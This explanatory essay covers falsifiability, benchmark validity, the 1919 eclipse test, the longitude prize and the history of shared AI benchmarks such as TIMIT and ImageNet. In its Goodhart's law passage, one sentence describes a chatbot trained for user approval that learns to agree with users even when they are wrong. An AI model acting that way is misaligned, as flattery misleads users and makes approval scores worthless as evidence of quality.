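# Falsifiability and measurable goals in judging progress toward advanced AI

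## What it means for a claim about AI progress to be testable

Claims about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) range from single test results to predictions about the whole field. A news story might include both "this model scores 90% on test X" and "we are close to AGI". A model is a trained AI system, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a contested term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Anyone with the test, the answer key and access to the model can check the score by running the test again, but deciding what the score is evidence of is harder. The claim about AGI cannot be checked this way because it includes no date after which "close" would be wrong, and researchers have no agreed test for whether a system is an AGI.

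Judging AI progress requires some ideas from the philosophy of science and some from educational and psychological testing. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about what it takes to test a claim, mostly with physics in mind. Testing specialists have separate theories about what one can conclude from a score.

### Falsifiability

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed this as the mark of a scientific theory. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), he traces the idea to 1919, when friends admired Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's psychology because each seemed to explain everything. Popper applied the two psychological theories to a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could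 attribute the drowning to repression and the rescue to sublimation. An Adlerian could attribute both to feelings of inferiority, since each man needed to prove that he dared. Popper could think of no human behaviour that the theories couldn't explain, and came to see this as their weakness. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight bends near the sun by an amount astronomers could measure, so their observations could have contradicted it.

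On this view, a good theory rules out certain outcomes, and the more it rules out the better. Confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions, ones that people without the theory would have expected to fail. Some claims are also more testable than others. "AI will change how people work" is hard to test because it fits almost any future. "By the end of 2028 a model will translate a new novel so well that three professional translators find no serious error" is easier to test because it rules out many outcomes, and adding "without human help" would rule out more.

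Popper thought an unfalsifiable theory could still have value, and he expected parts of Freud's and Adler's work to find a place one day in a testable psychology. Similarly, the claim "we are close to AGI" could still be true, but it is unfalsifiable as it stands because nothing anyone observes next year will count against it.

### Where to put the blame for a failed prediction

Refutation is less simple than this suggests. The physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, pointed out that no theory yields a prediction by itself. A physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions: about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of accepted physics. Write T for the theory, A for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation. The physicist has derived

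(T ∧ A) → O

and if O fails to appear, what follows is only that T and A are not both true. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the speeds and found the reverse. For Duhem that result condemned Newton's whole system without showing whether the fault lay in the projectiles or in some assumption about the forces that water exerts on them. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. Duhem's physicist is more like a doctor, who has to work out the illness from symptoms of the whole body.

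The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Quine wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one makes drastic enough changes to one's other beliefs. Someone determined to believe there are brick houses on Elm Street could walk down the street, see none, and blame a hallucination. Quine was describing what logic permits, and thought that in practice people prefer to disturb their existing beliefs as little as they can.

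Popper knew that such rescues were always possible and held that they reduced or destroyed a theory's scientific standing. But some rescues turn out to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares two cases. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the anomaly had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

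Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, gave the best-known account of what separates a good patch from a bad one. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) argues for judging a whole research programme, which has a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that its supporters adjust when predictions fail. All programmes have anomalies, but the good ones also predict novel facts. Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to calculate the return of a comet, which came back after Halley's death. *Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos, 1970) gives the exact definitions. A series of patched theories is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some fact that nobody expected before, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions also come true. A series that fails either test is degenerating. Neptune was progressive on both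 counts. Vulcan was a respectable patch when astronomers proposed it, because they could search for it, but it failed when they found nothing.

When evidence counts against a claim about AI, its defenders can keep the claim testable by making a new prediction. Suppose someone holds that language models only reproduce the text they were trained on. A model then solves a hard mathematics problem, and the defender replies that a similar problem must have been in its training data. That reply can be tested if the defender also predicts that the model will fail on problems written after its training ended, since anybody can write such problems. But if the defender gives the same reply to every success and predicts nothing, the reply only shields the claim from evidence. Enthusiasts do something similar when they blame every failure on badly worded instructions, though their reply is fair if they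 can then produce wording that works.

Lakatos set no deadline for giving up on a degenerating research programme. New programmes may need decades before they predict anything, and he thought it honest to stay with a degenerating one and try to turn it round. This is reasonable advice for physicists, but it is not much use to someone who has to decide this year whether a claim about AI has failed. It helps more to settle the auxiliary assumptions before the test. If both sides have already agreed on the instructions, the time limit and the scoring, the loser has fewer ways to explain away the result.

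### Theories, forecasts, goals and measurements

Some confusion about AI progress comes from asking whether something is falsifiable when falsifiability doesn't apply to it.

A theory is a general account with consequences for cases nobody has examined yet. Modern AI has few theories. Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers mostly start from a system that works and explore from there. They seldom set out to confirm or refute a stated prediction. Scaling laws are among the exceptions. These formulas relate a model's error at the end of training, its "loss", to the model's size or the amount of computation or data used to train it. They have held across many orders of magnitude, so researchers can predict a large model's loss before training it, and a loss far off the curve would count against the law. Researchers still revise the exact form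 of these laws. Loss also doesn't measure skill at any job, so a claim about jobs needs further assumptions.

A forecast is a claim about a particular outcome, usually by a date. It can turn out to be false even if it is based only on a hunch. For example, "A model will score above 95% on test X by June 2028" is a forecast that can be checked in July 2028.

"Build a model that scores above 95% on test X" is a goal. Missing it refutes a claim only if somebody had predicted success. Duhem similarly distinguished experiments that test a theory from "experiments of application", such as measuring a battery's voltage in order to light a bulb, where the experimenter relies on accepted theories without questioning them and aims only to get the bulb to light. The most useful goals are measurable targets, stated so that people who otherwise disagree can agree on whether someone has met them.

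A measurement is a result such as "the model answered 90 of 100 questions correctly". The result is false if someone miscounted. In most disputes about AI scores, though, both sides accept the count and disagree about validity, which is whether the number supports the conclusion that people draw from it.

The term "AGI" is a descriptor, a word for a kind of system, so it can't be true or false. Critics are therefore right to call it unfalsifiable, but that is not an objection to the term. Its vagueness is a better objection, because it makes every claim that uses the term vague too. "An outside body will publicly confirm that an AGI exists by the end of year Y" is a forecast for any given Y, and the versions with 2000 and 2010 have already failed. "There will be an AGI some day" can never be proved false, because there is always more time. A sceptic's claim that no machine will ever do a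 particular task can be, because one machine that does the task is enough. "We are close to AGI" is best read as a forecast that lacks both a date and a test.

### The vocabulary of tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In MNIST, an old and simple benchmark, the system identifies handwritten digits in small grey images, and its score is the share it gets right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four components of a benchmark: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard.

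The evaluation part should be a held-out test set, meaning examples that developers keep away from the system while they build it, much as a teacher keeps the exam questions out of the homework. There is a statistical reason for this. Let f(x) be the model's answer to question x, let y be the correct answer, and let ℓ be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The model's error on n held-out questions is

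(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and this number estimates the error one should expect on new questions of the same kind. Three conditions together are enough to justify the estimate: the questions are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, violates the condition of independence. It gives the model the same advantage as a student who has seen the exam beforehand. Training datasets are now so large that, as Nguyen notes, it is often unclear how much of a benchmark they contain.

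A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems. Current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 digits, so a few illegible digits could decide which method ranks first. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic study of saturation.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people optimise for it. If developers train a chatbot to win users' approval, it may learn to agree with users even when they are wrong, and high approval is then weaker evidence that its answers are good.

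A test can avoid all these problems and still mislead. Nguyen recalls a well-known finding that image classifiers recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. If the held-out photographs also show cows on grass, a classifier will score highly partly because it recognises the grass.

### From a score to a conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a scheme from the theory of educational testing to keep track of such problems. Let M(F) be the measured scores of a set of models F, let I be the inference someone wants to draw, and let A be the additional assumptions. Then

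M(F) ∧ A → I

The form is close to Duhem's. There the auxiliary assumptions led from a theory to an observation; here they lead from an observation to a conclusion, and the conclusion is only as well supported as they are. A validity argument states these assumptions and gives the evidence for each. It takes four steps:

1. Define the intended inference.
2. Specify the conditions under which it would be valid.
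3. Provide evidence for and against those conditions.
4. Constrain the inference to what the evidence supports, and go through the steps again.

In a hypothetical case, a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly on a written exam for bookkeepers, and its developer announces that the model can do a bookkeeper's job. M is the 90% score, and I is the claim about the job.

Claim I contains three smaller claims, each with its own conditions: that the model would do about as well on new questions of the same kind, that it would do as well on other bookkeeping exams, and that such exams capture what bookkeepers do. The claim about new questions requires that the old ones were not in the training data. Sampling error matters less, since with 200 questions chance accounts for roughly four percentage points either way. The claim about the job requires that the exam covers the main parts of the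 work, including those that are hard to test in an exam.

An examiner writes 200 new questions, and the model answers 81% correctly. Contamination would explain the drop, but so would harder questions, which is Duhem's problem again. The examiner therefore gives both the original and new exams to a group of human candidates. They do equally well on each, which makes contamination the more likely explanation. A small firm then provides 20 real sets of accounts, with missing receipts and two suppliers of the same name, and the model completes 9 correctly. These results support only a narrower version of the announcement, something like "the model answers about four in five new exam questions correctly, and in one small trial it completed fewer than half of the real accounts". An employer deciding whether to let the model do its accounts would need a further argument about what mistakes cost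 and who would catch them.

The broader the conclusion, the more A has to contain. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it somewhat ironic that researchers adopted benchmarks to get away from grand claims about general intelligence and now base such claims on benchmark scores. A test cannot sample a general capability directly, in the way that an exam can sample questions about invoices. Inferring a general capability from scores also requires a theory of what the capability is, how it relates to other capabilities and which observable behaviour it should produce. Psychologists have worked on such theories of human intelligence for decades and still find them hard to establish, and it is not clear that these theories apply to language models at all.

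## The 1919 eclipse and the longitude prize: a theory that could fail and a target that could be met

Popper's example of a theory that made risky predictions was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which astronomers tested during a total solar eclipse on 29 May 1919. The British Parliament had set a different kind of test in 1714, when it offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea to a stated accuracy. Both tests produced numerical results, and people argued about both for years.

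### Three predictions for one eclipse

*A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) begins with three possibilities. If gravity does not act on light, a star seen close to the sun's edge appears where it does at night. If light falls as ordinary matter does under Newton's law, the star appears 0.87 arcseconds further from the sun. Under Einstein's general relativity, the shift is 1.75 arcseconds. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, and 1.75 arcseconds is about the width of a large coin seen from three kilometres away.

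Einstein had calculated the smaller figure in 1911, before finishing the theory. It came to be called Newtonian because the German astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner had published a similar value in 1804 using only Newton's physics, as Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* explains. The completed theory of 1915 added the curvature of space-time around the sun, which doubled the figure. Einstein stressed that the theory contained nothing he could adjust to change the prediction. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020) treat this point as central to the test in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*.

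Stars that close to the sun are visible only during a total eclipse. Expeditions to the eclipses of 1912, 1914 and 1918 had published no usable result, mostly because of bad weather and war. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, noticed that during the May 1919 eclipse the sun would appear among the Hyades, a cluster with unusually many bright stars.

### From glass plates to a number

Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson, of the Royal Observatory at Greenwich, took two telescopes to Sobral in northern Brazil. One was an astrographic telescope, built to photograph a wide field of stars, and the other was an auxiliary with a 4-inch lens. Arthur Eddington, who directed the Cambridge Observatory, and the clockmaker Edwin Cottingham took another astrographic telescope to Príncipe, an island off West Africa. All three telescopes lay flat, and clockwork-driven mirrors reflected the sky into them.

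The astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed sun on glass plates and compared these with night-time plates of the same stars. Crommelin and Davidson went back to their telescopes in July to take the night-time plates. Eddington would have had to wait several months on Príncipe to do the same, so he used plates taken at Oxford with the same lens. He also photographed a second group of stars from Príncipe and compared them with F. A. Bellamy's earlier Oxford plates of that group, to check that the change of site had not shifted the images.

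The shifts on the plates were about a hundredth of a millimetre, and gravity was not the only thing that could cause them. For each star the astronomers wrote the measured shift in two directions as

Dx = ax + by + c + αEx

Dy = dx + ey + f + αEy

Here x and y are the star's position relative to the sun. The terms c and f allow for plates that don't line up at the centre, b and d for a slight rotation, and a and e for a difference in scale. Ex and Ey are the pattern of shifts that gravity should produce, and α is the size of the effect. Seven stars give fourteen equations for seven unknowns. Scale was the difficult correction, because the astronomers needed good images of stars at various distances from the sun to distinguish it from gravity. A change of scale shifts the far stars most, whereas gravity shifts the near ones most.

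They announced the results in London on 6 November 1919. The comparison of the three instruments below uses the errors as Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody give them, converted to modern standard deviations.

| Instrument | Eclipse plates used | Deflection at the sun's edge (arcseconds) | Distance from Einstein's 1.75 | Distance from the Newtonian 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.3 standard deviations | 6.2 standard deviations |
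| Príncipe, astrographic | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | 0.93 or 1.52 | no error published | no error published |

The evidence against the Newtonian figure of 0.87 came almost entirely from the 4-inch lens. Cloud had spoilt most of the Príncipe plates, and the two good ones were not enough to rule out that figure by themselves.

### The plates that Dyson set aside

The third instrument's main result, 0.93, was close to the Newtonian figure, and the astronomers gave it little weight. Their doubts began before anyone had measured a star on its plates. At three in the morning on 30 May, the night after the eclipse, the observers at Sobral examined the first four astrographic plates, found the stars badly out of focus, and wrote that it seemed "doubtful whether much can be got from these plates". They blamed the sun's heat for distorting the mirror, and by July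 the telescope was back in focus although they had not adjusted it.

The astronomers could not tell whether the heat had changed the scale of the photographs or only blurred them. They got a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds when they took the scale from the eclipse plates themselves, and 1.52 when they assumed the heat had not changed it. Single plates ranged from 0 to 1.91. This was an example of Duhem's problem, since which theory the plates supported depended on an auxiliary assumption about a warm mirror.

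In 1980 the philosophers of science John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the astronomers had confirmed Einstein's theory only by throwing out part of their data. They thought the rejected plates were about as good as the ones from Príncipe and accused Eddington of bias. Eddington did have motives for bias, since he already believed the theory and, as a pacifist, hoped that a British confirmation of a German's work would help reconcile the two countries' scientists. The story became exaggerated as it spread, and in 1988 Stephen Hawking wrote that the errors had been as large as the effect, although for the 4-inch lens they were about a tenth of it.

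In *Not Only Because of Theory*, the historian Daniel Kennefick (2007) found from letters and worksheets that the Greenwich team had analysed the Sobral plates without Eddington, who learned of the 4-inch result by letter. The decision to reject the astrographic plates appears in the worksheets in what looks like the handwriting of Dyson, who doubted the theory. Dyson's first draft averaged the results from the two Sobral instruments, which gave 1.83, very near Einstein's figure. Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to get a better match by averaging a result that agreed with one that didn't. Kennefick concedes that Eddington's enthusiasm may have encouraged him to extract a result from the Príncipe plates when another astronomer would have given up on them.

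Letters can clear someone of a motive, but the plates are better evidence of whether the decision was right. In 1979, a year before the accusation, staff of the Royal Greenwich Observatory published new measurements of the surviving Sobral plates, made with a modern machine. The 4-inch plates now gave 1.90 ± 0.11. The rejected plates gave 1.55 ± 0.34, close to the figure the 1919 team had got by assuming an unchanged scale. The observatory staff measured each plate in both directions, whereas the 1919 team had measured the rejected plates in only one, which made the scale harder to determine. Hardly anyone noticed the 1979 paper, and Kennefick could not find any other paper that cited it.

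Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody then found a mistake in the 1980 argument. Earman and Glymour had used the spread among the individual rejected plates, 0.48 arcseconds, as the full uncertainty of the plates' average, leaving out the systematic error from the mirror. Even with this understated uncertainty, combining all three instruments gives 1.82 ± 0.16 arcseconds, which is closer to Einstein's prediction than the result without the rejected plates. The calculation is only a rough guide, because errors from a distorted mirror don't average out as random ones do. Still, it is hard to see how keeping the plates could have supported the Newtonian value.

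The test was strong mainly because the rival predictions were made before the eclipse and were far apart. The gap between 0.87 and 1.75 was nearly five times the standard deviation of the best instrument. The test could not have distinguished Einstein's theory from one predicting 1.6, and later eclipse expeditions had little success in measuring the deflection more precisely. Dyson and colleagues were also fairly careful in their claims. Einstein's theory also predicted a reddening of light leaving the sun, which an American astronomer had looked for and failed to find. They wrote that this failure might force changes elsewhere in the theory, and claimed only that its law of gravitation was right for light and for Mercury. They also recommended repeating the observation, and an expedition to the 1922 eclipse got a result that agreed with theirs.

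### A reward for accuracy at sea

Sailors in 1714 could find their latitude but had no reliable way to find their longitude. In principle, a navigator could work it out by comparing the ship's local time with the time at its home port. The earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so each degree of longitude between them makes a difference of four minutes. The navigator could get local time from the sun, but no clock of the period kept the home port's time accurately through weeks of rolling and changes in temperature. Astronomers hoped to find the home port's time from the moon's position among the stars or from the moons of Jupiter.

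Parliament did not choose between these approaches. The rewards in *An Act for Providing a Publick Reward*, transcribed by Royal Museums Greenwich, depended only on accuracy:

- £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree of a great circle, or 60 geographical miles;
- £15,000 for two-thirds of that distance, or 40 miles;
- £20,000 for half of it, or 30 miles.

The Act also specified how a method would earn the money. According to *The Longitude Reward*, half was due when the Commissioners of Longitude agreed that the method worked up to 80 miles from shore. The other half was due if it stayed accurate on a voyage from Britain to the West Indies. This was a very good measurable target for its time. But the method also had to be "practicable and useful at sea", as quoted by the Cambridge Digital Library, and Parliament set no numerical standard for that requirement.

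John Harrison was a carpenter who taught himself to make clocks. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* describes his attempts to build one for use at sea. The first was tested on a voyage to Lisbon in 1736. The third took him 19 years and never kept time well enough. The fourth, now known as H4, looked like a large pocket watch. In 1761 his son William set off with it for Jamaica.

To win the top reward, the watch could be wrong by at most 1 minute 54 seconds after 81 days, according to a Harrison biography excerpted in HPDST's *Trial of H.4 to Jamaica*. The Captain Cook Society's *Solving the problem of longitude* reports that it was five seconds slow, an error of little more than a mile, after an allowance of two and two-thirds seconds a day for its known rate of error. Over 81 days the allowance adds up to more than three and a half minutes, so without it the watch would have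 failed. The correction was legitimate if the Harrisons had settled the rate beforehand, as the Society says they did, because a steady error of known size can be corrected for exactly.

Jamaica's position was uncertain too. The magazine Ocean Navigator compared charts and manuals of the time with the modern position of Port Royal and found them wrong by between 32 and 60 seconds of time. Nobody could have used them to verify an error of five seconds. But even if the reference was off by a minute, the watch would still have been inside the limit, so the uncertainty weakens the five-second figure more than the claim that Harrison met the target.

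### Why the Board kept the money

The Board of Longitude decided that the experiments "have not been sufficient to determine the Longitude at sea". Its minutes, held by the Cambridge Digital Library, record a grant of £2,500 for a useful invention and an order for a second voyage. The Captain Cook Society says that the Board thought the result a fluke. The resolution in the minutes doesn't use that word, though the minutes are incomplete and often rest on one person's notes. The worry would have been reasonable, because a watch that runs fast for some weeks and slow for others can be almost right on arrival by luck, and a single voyage cannot rule that out.

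For the second trial, to Barbados in 1764, the Board sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to establish the island's longitude from Jupiter's moons. After seven weeks, H4 was wrong by 38.4 seconds, or 9.6 miles, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. Other accounts differ by a few seconds. Maskelyne's observations put the island within 8.77 miles of its true position, according to HPDST's *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies*, so the reference was about as inaccurate as the watch. Even added together, the two errors would have come to less than 20 miles, and the limit was 30.

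In February 1765 the Board accepted that H4 had met the strictest target in the Act, but it did not recommend paying the £20,000 in full. Harrison would get half after explaining how the watch worked, and the rest, less what he had already received, once other makers had produced watches as good. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison* describes an offer that required the new watches to pass their own trial, to within the same half degree. Parliament put the Board's recommendations into law that May.

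The Harrisons complained that the Board had changed the rules after they had won. They had a strong case on the measured results, since H4 had achieved the accuracy the 1714 Act required on the voyage it specified. But the Act offered its reward for a "practicable and useful" method, and one watch that only one elderly man could make was of limited use to a navy. The Board's new conditions made that vague phrase testable, though it would have been fairer to set them before the ship sailed.

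A further test at Greenwich settled nothing. Over ten months from May 1766, Maskelyne found that the watch gained nearly 20 seconds a day, and concluded that taking it apart and reassembling it had altered its rate. Harrison had recently explained its construction to a committee that included Maskelyne. Harrison pointed out in his *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* that Maskelyne had kept the key to the clock used for the comparison. Harrison obtained more money in 1773–74, after an appeal to the King. The doubt about copying was partly justified. Other makers did build such timekeepers, but the early ones were very expensive, and ships adopted them widely only around the start of the 1800s, after clockmakers had simplified the design.

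### Testing an explanation and rewarding performance

An apparent shift of an arcsecond in a star's position has no practical use. The eclipse measurement mattered because different accounts of gravity implied different values for the shift. The astronomers therefore had to consider what else could have moved the star, since the right value would have been worthless to them if it had the wrong cause. Gas around the sun would also bend light, for instance, so Dyson and colleagues calculated how dense it would have to be and found the answer absurd.

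Sailors wanted an accurate longitude. Harrison could have been wrong about why H4 kept good time, and the ship would still have reached port. The Board asked for the watch's principles so that other people could build one that performed as well.

Benchmark-driven AI at first looks much more like the longitude prize. Benchmarks reward a high score however the system achieves it, and researchers seldom have a theory to confirm, as Nguyen observed. The history of H4 also supports this approach. Hardly anyone in the 1750s took a pocket watch seriously as a precision instrument, and a committee choosing the most promising theory would probably have backed the astronomers. Because the target could be met by any method, a self-taught carpenter had the chance to prove them wrong. On this view, a benchmark is not defective just because nobody can explain the winning system.

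The case for the eclipse starts from the fact that people treat a model's exam score as evidence of something else, such as whether it has learned bookkeeping or memorised the exam. Parliament wanted ships to know their position to within 30 miles and tested that directly, but nobody needs a machine to answer exam questions whose answers are already on file. Learning and memorisation are rival explanations of the same score, and they can be made to predict different numbers. Suppose a model gets 90% on a published exam. Its critics predict that it will fall to about 50% on new questions of the same difficulty, while its developer predicts that it will stay near 90%. With 200 new questions, the standard deviation due to chance is about 3.5 percentage points at the lower figure. The two predictions are about eleven standard deviations apart, so the exam can distinguish them more sharply than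 the 4-inch lens distinguished Newton's prediction from Einstein's.

Developers mostly use benchmarks as targets, like the longitude prize, but the eclipse is the better model for anyone who wants to infer an ability from a score. A developer who stops at the first 90% has met a target but has not yet tested an explanation for the score. If the second exam came out at 70%, which neither side predicted, both would have to look for a fault in the measurement, like the warm mirror in 1919.

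## Speech recognition and ImageNet: shared tests as the measure of progress

For its first thirty years, AI research had nothing like the Longitude Act. Researchers usually demonstrated their systems on examples they had chosen themselves, and funding agencies had to judge how impressive the results were. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. One of them described the early performance metrics as "Oh my God it does that?"

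In the 1960s this stopped being enough in machine translation and speech recognition. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, played a part in both.

### How two fields lost their funders' trust

The US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade when they asked for an independent assessment. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, in 1964, with Pierce as chairman.

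ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as useful translation by computer with no human editing, and concluded that nobody had achieved it for general scientific text. After eight years of work, a group at Georgetown University still needed people to correct the computer's output in 1962, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. In a 1965 test, people reading Russian physics documents in raw computer translation were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than with a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Even after an editor had corrected the output, comprehension was 13% lower.

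In January 1954, Georgetown and IBM gave a famous demonstration of machine translation, with sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal". ALPAC printed twelve of the 1954 sentences after samples from four recent systems, and the older ones were easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, sees this as perhaps a major flaw in the committee's method, because the 1954 program handled only a small set of sentences, while the later systems had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them. Hutchins is right that the comparison doesn't show translation getting worse, but it does show that the demonstration was weak evidence, since the people giving it had picked the sentences.

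ALPAC concluded that machine translation was very unlikely to arrive soon, though it did not call it impossible. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on the study of language with computers. But according to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, although several projects had closed before it appeared and a few continued into the 1970s. Nelson (1967), covering the report for *Science*, found only a few US institutions still working on the problem. Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor and that the money had bought little, but he criticizes the committee for considering only the US government's need to read Russian and ignoring what businesses elsewhere might want.

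In 1969 Pierce attacked speech recognition in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. Pierce wrote that the field "has glamor" and had money, but that its results were "less glamorous" (quoted in slides from IEEE, 2021). Furui (2015), in an article with the same title, summarises Pierce's argument that people hear less than they think and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, for example, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language before it could recognise speech in general. He also called the research a deception and a waste of money, and complained that researchers were gaining experience without running experiments. Bell Labs stopped its work on speech recognition for several years.

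The argument about memory was weaker for special-purpose systems. Someone booking a flight says a fairly limited range of things, and a programmer can build expectations about them into the system. The complaint about experiments was harder to answer. A system that worked on one laboratory's recordings might not work on another's, and laboratories with different recordings could not compare results.

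### The Common Task Framework

The remedy was to give everyone the same test. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes an earlier, small-scale example from Bell Labs in 1959. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky collected 1,800 handwritten characters, the 26 capital letters and ten digits from each of 50 people, and stored them on punch cards. They then tested Woody Bledsoe's recognition method and reported that they could not reproduce his results.

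Bledsoe was surprised at how low their numbers were and asked for the cards. He developed his method on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other ten, and got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow, at another company, split the writers the same way and got 41.7% wrong. A later team at the Stanford Research Institute reduced the error to 31.7% and found that human readers got 15.7% wrong. With shared cards, researchers could compare percentages instead of disputing whether a method worked. But Highleyman soon left the field, perhaps fewer than twenty copies of the cards were ever mailed, and hardly anyone remembered them by the 1980s.

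DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, took up the idea in the second half of that decade. By Hardt and Recht's account, funders had again grown wary of AI because it had promised too much, and the DARPA programme manager Charles Wayne proposed stricter evaluation to get round this. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a different order of events, in which the slump in funding was partly caused by a 1987 DARPA speech test where leading AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods. Both accounts could be right if the test deepened a slump that had already begun.

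Freiesleben and Zezulka describe DARPA's arrangement under its usual name, the Common Task Framework. It has four main elements:

- Everyone gets the same training data, so a better result is more likely to come from a better method than from better recordings.
- The organisers hold back the test data, so nobody can tune a system to the answers.
- Everyone agrees on the metric beforehand, so nobody can choose the most flattering one afterwards.
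- A neutral body does the scoring. For speech, Wayne enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also prepared the data.

One of the first datasets, TIMIT, came out on a CD-ROM in December 1988. It held about five hours of speech from 630 people reading ten sentences each, and was already divided into training and test sets.

The usual metric in speech recognition is the word error rate. The scorer lines up the system's output with a correct transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that separates them. These consist of S substituted words, D deleted words and I inserted words. If the transcript has N words,

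WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone reads the TIMIT sentence "Jane may earn more money by working hard", and the system produces "Jane may urn more money working hard today". The system has substituted "urn" for "earn", deleted "by" and inserted "today". That makes three errors in an eight-word sentence, so the word error rate is 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% if a system inserts enough extra words. The metric counts all words equally, so dropping "not" from a doctor's instruction raises the rate as much as dropping "the". It is a crude measure of understanding, but two laboratories that disagree about other things will still get the same number from the same output.

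*Datasets*, a chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, quotes the language researcher Kenneth Church on why the programme worked. Church called it "glamour-and-deceit-proof", apparently in answer to Pierce, and funders kept paying because they could see the error rates fall. Researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

Many researchers credit Wayne's programme with starting a revolution in speech recognition, and in 2021 Hardt and Recht wrote that even small devices recognised speech reliably. That was half a century after Pierce's letter, so Pierce was right that general-purpose recognition was far away. His claim that a machine would first need a native speaker's intelligence looks less accurate. These systems use statistics about which words tend to follow which, and few people in 1969 would have called that intelligence,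 though a defender of Pierce could say that the statistics contain much of a native speaker's knowledge.

Most of the people on the TIMIT recordings worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and about 92% were white. A low error rate on TIMIT was good evidence that a system worked well for similar speakers, but much weaker evidence that it worked well for everyone else. Early systems did work less well for some groups than for others.

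### ImageNet and the result of 2012

Early computer vision researchers were similarly optimistic. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading AI researchers, gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". More than forty years later, vision researchers got a shared test much larger than any before it.

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted under nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. Its makers searched the web for pictures of each noun, mostly on the photo-sharing site Flickr. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to check whether each picture matched its noun. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part over several years.

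The annual ImageNet challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used 1,000 of the categories. A system had to name the category of each test photograph, and the main metric counted its answer as correct if any of five guesses matched the answer key. Five guesses were allowed because many photographs show more than one thing. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have several plausible labels, but the answer key gives only one.

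In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, a program with many numerical settings that training adjusts to fit examples, in the ImageNet competition. Their network, now known as AlexNet, beat the other entries by about 11 percentage points. Neural networks had been out of favour since the 1990s, partly because rival methods had matched them on small tests such as recognising handwritten digits. On ImageNet's test with 1,000 categories, the network's advantage was immediately clear.

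Most of the field changed direction after AlexNet's win, which began the deep learning boom that also led to today's language models. The best error rate in the challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Techniques such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, became standard because they improved ImageNet scores.

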